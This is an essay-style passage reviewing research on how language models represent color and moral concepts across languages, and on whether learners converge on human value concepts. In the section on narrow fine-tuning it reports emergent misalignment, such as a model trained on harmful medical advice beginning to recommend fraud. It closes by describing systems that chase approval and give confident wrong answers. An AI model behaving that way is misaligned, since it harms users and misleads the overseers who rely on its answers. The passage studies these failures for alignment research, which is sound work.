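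A system might score well just because its categories are compact. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore shifted each final system around the hue circle, which kept its shape but moved its boundaries. Gemini's systems became significantly less efficient and less like human ones, so their original boundaries had been in roughly the right places. The results for the other models were less clear.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficient categories and are not merely imitating their training data. The invented words rule out simple copying of English names. But Gemini may have recognized the numbers as color codes, and if so, it could have drawn on what people have written about colors.

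In another experiment, Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini did poorly when given the sizes and angles as numbers, but it formed increasingly compact categories when shown pictures. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that numbers work for color because color codes are common online, whereas nobody writes about these circles. If Gemini had a general preference for compact categories, it should have succeeded with the numbers for circles as well as those for colors. Its success with color therefore seems to depend partly on human text or images.

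### Color inside the network

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined how six models represent colors internally, which a model's answers do not reveal. The models processed color descriptions such as "dark green" in several languages. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a new list of numbers, and at every layer Loyola and colleagues measured which descriptions had similar lists.

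They made two comparisons, using a score that is 1 when two patterns of similarity match perfectly. The first was between languages, testing for example whether a model that represents "red" as close to "orange" also represents *rojo* as close to *naranja*. The average score was between 0.56 and 0.71 in the first layer and between 0.29 and 0.56 in the last. The second comparison was with CIELAB, and the scores were mostly below 0.2. Descriptions that contained a basic color term reached 0.31 to 0.41 in the best layers, while others, such as "dull teal" or "shark skin", reached only about 0.1.

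The low scores for perception are partly unavoidable. People call many different shades "green", and a network that receives only the word must represent them all the same way, so even a model that perfectly encoded how colors look could not score 1. Some of the agreement between languages in early layers may come from shared spellings, as with "orange" in English and French.

Still, the models' results in different languages were much more similar to one another than to human vision. Loyola and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how people write about colors across languages. The same may be true of values. A model may represent "cruel" and its translations alike because people write about cruelty in similar ways everywhere, which would not show that the model groups cruel acts as people do.

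### Moral dilemmas in six languages

There is no chart of acts like the chart of colors, so research on models and morality mostly uses written dilemmas. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a collection of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A language model wrote some of the dilemmas by varying 16 stories from psychological research, and others came from Reddit posts. Three speakers of each language chose between two possible actions in each dilemma, and some also rated the principles and concerns behind their choice.

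Speakers split almost evenly between the two actions in every language, as one would hope with real dilemmas. Their reasons differed more, with Hindi and Arabic speakers giving more weight to sacred values, for example, and Chinese speakers to politeness. Kumar and Jurgens then tested whether three small models could predict a person's choice from their answers to questionnaires about moral and cultural values. The predictions were not significantly better than chance. Those models are now old, but the result fits research on people, which finds that general values predict particular decisions poorly.

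*One Model, Many Morals* used UniMoral and three other sets of moral questions to compare 13 newer models. It scored them by F1, which is 1 if a model's answers always match those of human judges. On UniMoral the average score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. So the models agreed most with English speakers, even though the human answers for each language came from its own speakers.

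The study concludes that translation cannot explain the advantage of English, because UniMoral is "natively available" in all six languages. However, only the answers are native. Kumar and Jurgens prepared the dilemmas in English and translated them by machine, though people checked the translations. A Hindi speaker and a model may therefore both have been responding to a stilted translation of an American family quarrel.

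The lowest scores may reflect models favoring one option, or failing to give usable answers, rather than applying a different morality in Hindi. Suppose speakers choose each action half the time and a model always picks the first. It finds every case where the first action was right, but only half its choices are correct, so its F1 is 0.67 for that action and 0 for the other. The average is 0.33, almost exactly the result for Hindi, while random guessing would give about 0.5.

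The study also used a second model to classify Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations of its answers by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much they benefit or harm everyone affected, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. Human speakers in Kumar and Jurgens' data did not show the same pattern. Spanish speakers emphasized the general good, but Russian speakers leaned toward rules and duties. The comparison is rough, because people rated principles on a scale, while Qwen explained its answers in free text.

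A model may reason similarly about dilemmas in different languages because it learned a way of discussing them mainly from English. *One Model, Many Morals* offers evidence against this explanation from OLMo-2, whose training data is public. A search of that data for phrases from the model's answers found matches mostly in the same language as the answer. The paper infers that similar moral reasoning can develop from different sources.

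That inference is weak. The search looked for exact wording, and a Hindi phrase will almost never appear in an English document. OLMo-2 could have learned an argument in English and expressed it in Hindi, and the search would have missed it. Even in English, only about 3 percent of the words in its answers matched the training text. In addition, the finding about utilitarian explanations came from Qwen, not OLMo-2. We therefore cannot treat the similar explanations in five languages as five cases of people or machines arriving at the same moral ideas.

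### What survives translation into Polish

If moral categories differed greatly between languages, translation might remove the cues that a text is about fairness or loyalty. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* tested this with almost 52,000 Reddit and Twitter posts that people had labeled with the five categories of moral foundations theory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the posts into Polish.

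The study first compared each post with its translation, using a network that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The average similarity was 0.89, against about 0.30 for unrelated pairs. The study then trained simple classifiers to detect each moral category in English and in Polish. It measured their performance as the chance that a classifier scores a random post in the category higher than a random post outside it. Performance in the two languages typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

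The cues survive translation, even in sarcastic and vulgar posts. But the people who assigned the labels read the English originals, so the classifiers show only that a Polish translation contains enough information to recover an English reader's judgement. Similarly, someone could translate a list of containers into Spanish and still tell which ones English speakers call bottles, although *botella* covers a different set. To compare the categories themselves, researchers would need Polish speakers to label the translations without seeing the English labels, and ideally also posts that Poles had written about their own concerns.

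### Looking for a shared "good" and "bad"

Language models seem to bring different languages together internally. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a survey of research on language and perception, reports that their middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together even when the languages differ. This finding is about meaning in general. It would be more interesting to find that a model uses one internal pattern for badness in every language, whether the subject is a cruel king, a rotten yam or a broken promise.

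One way to look for such a pattern is to subtract the model's numbers for "good" from its numbers for "bad" in each language and check whether the differences point in the same direction. High agreement would not be enough, because if a model aligns its languages well overall, the difference between any two words will be similar in all of them. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) measured this consistency in a translation model for 15 pairs of related words, including opposites and kinship terms, and for seven unrelated pairs, such as "tree" and "red". The average was 0.82 for the related pairs and 0.86 for the unrelated ones.

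Researchers could run a better test by finding the direction from English examples and then using it to predict which unfamiliar acts the model rates as wrong in another language. They could also strengthen or weaken activity along that direction and see whether the model's judgements changed. If this altered judgements in Swahili as well as English, the model would be using the direction to evaluate acts in both languages.

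### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that models have a general representation of bad conduct comes from a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Since 2025, researchers have studied cases in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice might also begin to recommend fraud.

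The medical examples would not have mentioned fraud. If the model represented each kind of bad conduct separately, changing one should not affect the others. The spread suggests that the model connects them through something they have in common. This resembles Osgood's finding that people rate very different things on a single dimension from good to bad.

Research on the models' internal activity partly supports this idea. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work in which separately fine-tuned models developed similar patterns of activity when they behaved badly, and altering these patterns changed their behavior. The study itself ranked the components most involved in such behavior. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it examined, although components in the same place may do different jobs.

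Some of the structure seems to exist before the harmful training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use the original model's activity as it processed a question to predict how badly it would answer that question after fine-tuning. The bad behavior was broad but uneven across questions. The model probably connects some kinds of misconduct more closely than others, since a single switch from good to bad would have affected all questions more equally.

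*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Other researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. The internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment also did not consistently accompany bad behavior.

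Even if the effect is robust, the common factor may not be badness. In stories, a character who gives harmful advice is likely to lie and steal as well. Fine-tuning could lead the model to imitate that sort of character without changing how it evaluates anything. The model might still classify fraud as wrong while recommending it. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking fine-tuned models to judge other people's conduct as well as to give advice.

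Researchers do not seem to have tested whether emergent misalignment spreads from one language to another. Such a test could show whether models learn each language's own category of immoral acts, as well as whether they share meanings across languages. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model in English and another in Mandarin to encourage spitting and loud talk in public, then test both on betrayal and adultery. Most Beijing students called all four acts *bu daode*, while few Westerners called spitting or loud talk immoral. If the model had learned each language's category, the Mandarin training should spread further to betrayal and adultery than the English training. If both spread equally, the model would more likely be using one set of connections for the two languages.

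### Learners without human text

Even a model with a general representation of "bad" would have learned it from human writing, in which people regularly connect cruelty, theft and betrayal by condemning them. To find out whether another kind of learner would make the same connections, researchers need systems that have never had access to human language.

Carlsson and colleagues discuss an experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues in which neural networks learned to communicate about colors using signals of their own. The networks developed efficient naming systems that differed from human ones. Carlsson and colleagues' own networks, which also learned from earlier generations, developed systems closer to human ones. Learners that have to communicate may thus develop good categories that differ from ours.

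A similar experiment on values would need agents that could help, rob and deceive one another, and that developed signals to warn others about what an agent had done. If unrelated groups of agents repeatedly used one signal for both theft and deceit, this would be evidence that those acts belong together for non-human learners. The result would still depend on the needs the researchers gave the agents, since agents that could never lose anything would have no use for a signal for theft.

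## What a learner can infer about values from human language data

A learner could copy value concepts from what people write, or it could form them independently because they mark something that any good predictor of the world would represent. A learner that forms them independently should end up with much the same concepts whichever languages it reads, while the concepts of one that can only copy will depend heavily on the choice of languages.

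### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that affects distant things. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but an engineer who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation, because the effects of single atoms are lost in noise before they reach anything else. The second claim is that the concepts people use every day are such summaries. The third is that learners of many different designs will come to use roughly the same ones.

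Part of Wentworth's evidence is that people share words at all, and that children often learn a new word from only one to three examples. He and David Lorell explain why such fast learning is surprising in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Suppose a child described things by 20 yes-or-no features. There would be about a million possible kinds of thing (2²⁰), and a word could cover any combination of them. Each example would rule out half of the remaining meanings, so a child who considered every meaning equally likely would need about a million examples. Children must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. In *Interoperable High Level Structures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe children as forming concepts before attaching words to them.

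This is good evidence that humans share strong expectations about what words can mean, but weak evidence about other learners, because children have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them. It also doesn't show that each word has only one natural boundary. Children in Beijing presumably learn *bu daode* about as easily as children in Vancouver learn "immoral", although adults in the two cities apply the words differently. Value words may also take longer to learn than words like "dog", since parents spend years telling children what is and isn't fair.

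Wentworth and Lorell themselves suspect that adjectives are less convergent than nouns. Many adjectives describe features that depend on particular senses, so "red" is probably a less natural concept for a blind person or an alien than for a sighted human. Most value words are adjectives, and "bad" could depend on human feelings in the way "red" depends on human eyes.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

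A latent variable is something a learner does not observe directly but infers to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when two learners' latent variables have to match. They assume that both learners make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them differently. A latent *Λ* is natural if it meets two conditions:

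Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*)

Redundancy: *H*(*Λ* | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and *H*(*Λ* | *X*₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that once a learner knows *Λ*, seeing *X*₁ no longer helps it predict *X*₂. *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, so redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out *Λ* almost exactly. In their work on semantics, Wentworth and Lorell use a looser version of redundancy, which requires only that a learner could still work out *Λ* after ignoring any one part of the data.

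Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but nobody knows this in advance. Someone who flips it 1,000 times can estimate the bias with a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points, and so can someone who sees only the next 1,000 flips. The bias is therefore approximately redundant between the two batches. It also mediates between them, because 600 heads in the first batch is a good reason to expect about 600 in the second only if the bias isn't already known. Once it is known, the first batch doesn't help predict the second.

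Single flips satisfy only the looser version of redundancy. Any 999 of the flips give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but one flip gives very little information about it, so the strict version fails unless we group the flips into large batches.

Wentworth and Lorell calculated the error for a simpler question, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely at the start, someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, because their two batches can easily have different majorities.

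Any information that appears in both batches must also appear in anything that fully explains the connection between them. Another learner's explanation may be more complicated than the bias, but it has to include this shared information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The other learner might memorize the first batch and use that as its explanation, so a concept that we could recover from every possible explanation must be recoverable from the first batch alone. The same reasoning applies to the second batch.

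They tried the idea on measurements of about 150 irises by running the same sorting program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so the runs had found mostly the same kinds of iris. However, both runs used the same program and the same four measurements, so agreement was much easier to reach than it would be between a human and a machine.

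### Could other languages predict "bad"?

Researchers could treat languages like batches of coin flips. They would describe a few hundred acts without using value words, then ask speakers of each language whether their usual word for "bad" applies to each one. The latent variable would be a score for how bad each act is under whatever concept the languages share.

To test the looser redundancy condition, the researchers would estimate the scores from every language except, say, Swahili, and use them to predict which acts Swahili speakers call bad. The strict condition would require any single language to give almost the same scores as all the others together. To test mediation, they would look at the prediction errors that remain. If Spanish and Portuguese speakers both condemned eating meat on Good Friday more than the scores predicted, the scores would be missing something the two languages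 share, probably their Catholic history.

The researchers would have to leave out whole language families and regions, since Portuguese could predict Spanish just because the two are related. They should also check whether a simpler measure, such as how much injury an act causes, predicts the answers equally well. If it did, the languages might share a concept of harm but not a separate concept of badness.

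Nobody seems to have run this test for "bad", and the results so far for "immoral" are discouraging. Across the eight acts in the earlier table of Buchtel and colleagues' results, Western and Beijing answers correlate at about −0.1, so the Western answers don't help predict the Beijing ones. Those eight acts are not a random sample, and a fuller list might show a higher correlation. "Bad" could also pass the test even if "immoral" fails, because the Beijing students who did not call killing *bu daode* still called it wrong.

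### Objections to the theory

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviews Wentworth's work and finds several gaps. One is that redundancy depends on how we divide the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, we can learn something about one's position from the other's. This redundancy can disappear if we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. We can also create redundancy by including copies of a part.

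Copies are a serious problem for the proposed test of "bad", and are another form of Galton's problem. If researchers counted ten Arabic dialects as ten languages, a habit of Arabic speakers would look highly redundant. Translated web pages have the same effect on a language model's training data. The 2025 theorem does not solve this, because it assumes that both learners divide their observations in the same way. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that learners agree about which physical objects are near each other in space and time, but conduct has no such obvious divisions. One learner could treat failing to repay a loan as a kind of theft, while another treats it as a separate act.

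Another gap concerns whether natural abstractions are discrete, meaning clearly separate from one another. A learner could track a gear's speed, its temperature or any mixture of the two. Wentworth expects learners to use speed and temperature and ignore the mixtures, but Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that no theorem shows this. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader objected that different languages and cultures form different abstractions. Wentworth's reply to such worries was that people may lack a concept, as islanders near the equator may lack "snow", but two people will not have slightly different concepts of snow, because then they could not learn each other's words from a few examples.

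By this standard, "immoral" looks doubtful. The share of students who chose "immoral" or *bu daode* for spitting was 11 percent in Canada and Australia, 42 percent in Hong Kong and 70 percent in Beijing. Hong Kong's roughly midway figure suggests a gradual range of concepts, but it could also come from a mixture of students who each have one of two distinct concepts. To tell which, researchers would have to compare individual students' answers.

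Chan, Lang and Jenner also note that the theory measures how much information two learners share, but not how hard that information is to extract. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, yet nobody can read it without the key. A machine might contain the human concept "cruel" in this sense even if we had no practical way to find it.

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises the broader objection that learners converge only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. It describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. "Top half" is a useful concept for a player who scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, but not for one who scores for a black center and a white rim, even though both see the same grid. A defender of the hypothesis replied that learners need not have similar goals if they are capable enough at a wide range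 of tasks, and that the hypothesis is false if such learners don't converge. The objection is especially strong for value concepts, which depend on what a creature can gain or lose.

### Boundaries that depend on what people value

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most of the things people value for their own sake have boundaries that a learner would never draw through prediction alone. In *Unnatural Categories*, he calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves the body breathing. Both destroy organs, but most people would call only the second poison fatal because they care much more about the brain.

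Examples may not be enough to teach such a boundary. Yudkowsky imagines someone who trains a machine to make paperclips, using examples of paperclips and of near misses, such as staples. The machine passes every test, then fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules. Its trainer would have said these were not real paperclips, but never thought to mention them. The machine could ask only if it already had the right idea of what counts as asking and whom to ask.

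The comments on Wentworth's 2021 post include a legal example of this with a real value concept. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After airplanes were invented, this would have let landowners forbid flights overhead, so lawmakers changed the rule, choosing the new boundary partly because they wanted people to be able to fly. A learner that had read everything written about trespass before airplanes could have predicted this decision only by understanding what people wanted from both property and travel.

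In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that getting one part of human values wrong could ruin the rest. A powerful machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Another might produce the feeling of friendship or discovery without any friends or discoveries.

This argument concerns machines powerful enough to reshape the world; a chatbot that misjudges whether queue-jumping is rude does little damage. It also concerns missing values more than small disagreements, and people in Beijing and Vancouver presumably both dislike endless repetition. But it does show that moral vocabulary is an incomplete guide to values, because people seldom list what they take for granted. When people in eight communities described a good person, they mentioned generosity and honesty but not a wish for variety. A learner would be more likely to learn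 about boredom from novels and complaints about work than from lists of virtues.

### Why a predictor might learn human values anyway

Wentworth replies to this kind of pessimism in *Alignment By Default*. He argues that human values may be a messy product of evolution, but trees are too, and neural networks trained only to predict images still often develop a simple internal signal for "tree". He thinks "human" is probably a natural abstraction as well, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 percent chance that many systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

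He has since said that he is more confident that the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, and that he is unsure whether human values themselves are. The difference matters because a machine could learn our concepts of a forest and a sawmill without learning which we would rather keep.

Wentworth also accepts that a concept can become worth learning because influential creatures use it. A system that has to predict people will do better if it knows what they call bad, even if "bad" marks no division that would matter on a planet without people. Value concepts could then be natural for humans and have boundaries that depend on human needs, and a machine could still learn them as facts about people.

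### The category, its boundary and the ranking

A machine that learns values from language has to learn at least three things. The first is a category, such as immoral conduct. The second is the category's boundary, which determines whether spitting counts as immoral. The third is a ranking, which determines whether spitting is worse than killing and which value should take priority when two conflict.

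Westerners called killing immoral far more often than spitting, while Beijing students applied *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral", to spitting more often than to killing. A learner that knew only English and had a dictionary would find the matching category in Chinese but wrongly predict which acts it covers. A learner that took the Chinese figures as a measure of seriousness would make a worse mistake and conclude that Beijing students think spitting is worse than killing. The students were choosing the word that fitted each act best, and they weren't asked which act was worse.

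The choice of training languages probably matters least for widespread categories, since a learner could pick up "good", "bad" or deceit from almost any language. But it might never form a category that its languages lack, and if it knew only English, it couldn't tell that "bad" is widespread and "immoral" is not.

Boundaries depend much more on the mixture of languages. Suppose a learner pools Western and Beijing judgements without noting where each came from. If 90 percent are Western, it will call killing immoral 77 percent of the time and spitting 17 percent. With equal shares, the figures are about 62 and 41 percent, which match neither community. The learner will call spitting immoral more often than killing only if more than 71 percent of the judgements come from Beijing. Real language models can tell English from Chinese, so they could learn both boundaries, but the model that gave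 the same blue for English "blue" and Greek *ble* shows that they don't always learn each language's boundaries separately.

Adding languages may not help a machine learn how to rank values at all. Confucius and Xunzi disagreed about loyalty to a father while writing in the same language, and Hong Kong and Beijing students responded differently to the same Chinese word. Data from more languages would reveal more rankings, but could not determine which one the machine should follow. To learn even one community's ranking, the machine would need to know what people there give up when their values conflict, which word use rarely shows.

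### Concepts before values

Some researchers argue that concept alignment, meaning that a machine and a person represent a situation in similar terms, has to come before value alignment. One reason, which Wentworth points out, is that people care about things like trees and other people, not about arrangements of particles. A machine that lacks someone's concepts will misread what that person wants.

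Some anthropologists made a mistake of this kind about traditional Pacific navigators, according to another comment on Wentworth's post. While sailing between two islands, the navigators kept track of a third, which could be imaginary, to judge their progress against the stars. The anthropologists assumed that the third island was a refuge in case of trouble, and so attributed the practice to a concern for safety. They had observed the behavior correctly but inferred the wrong purpose because they lacked the concept behind it.

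A developer who wants a machine to act well also has to decide whose concepts its instructions refer to. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. This avoids fixing a boundary in advance that might fail in unforeseen cases, as the paperclip trainer's did. But ordinary senses differ between languages. Chinese speakers who were asked about *bu lunli*, a common academic translation of "unethical", most often mentioned insults and fighting. "Good" is probably a safer guide across languages than "ethical", though it leaves more of the boundary and the ranking to be settled in other ways.

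### Knowing a value and being moved by it

A machine could learn all of this and still not act on it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A con artist needs a good understanding of honesty to seem honest, and Williams's anthropologist can learn a code of honor without living by it. If Hare is right that people commend something when they call it good, a machine that only predicts where people will use "good" is not yet using the word as they do.

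Wentworth makes a similar distinction between learning human values and pointing a system at them. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody could use them as a goal without first finding them in the simulation. He hopes a system that already represents human values might adopt them as its goal when people train it with feedback. The danger is that it will instead learn to predict what earns approval. If the people giving feedback sometimes reward confident wrong answers, a system that aims at approval will give them.

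Wentworth's hope depends on feedback that is accurate enough to identify human values but too rough for the system to work out how people produce it. He acknowledged that no such middle range may exist. Even assuming the system represents human values simply, he gave this route only a 10 to 20 percent chance, and put the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10 percent.

Better language data would not show which goal a system had adopted. A system whose goal was to avoid cruelty and one whose only goal was to win approval would both benefit from precise information about what people call cruel, and both could pass a test on the word's meaning. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch what the systems do when a cruel act would win approval.
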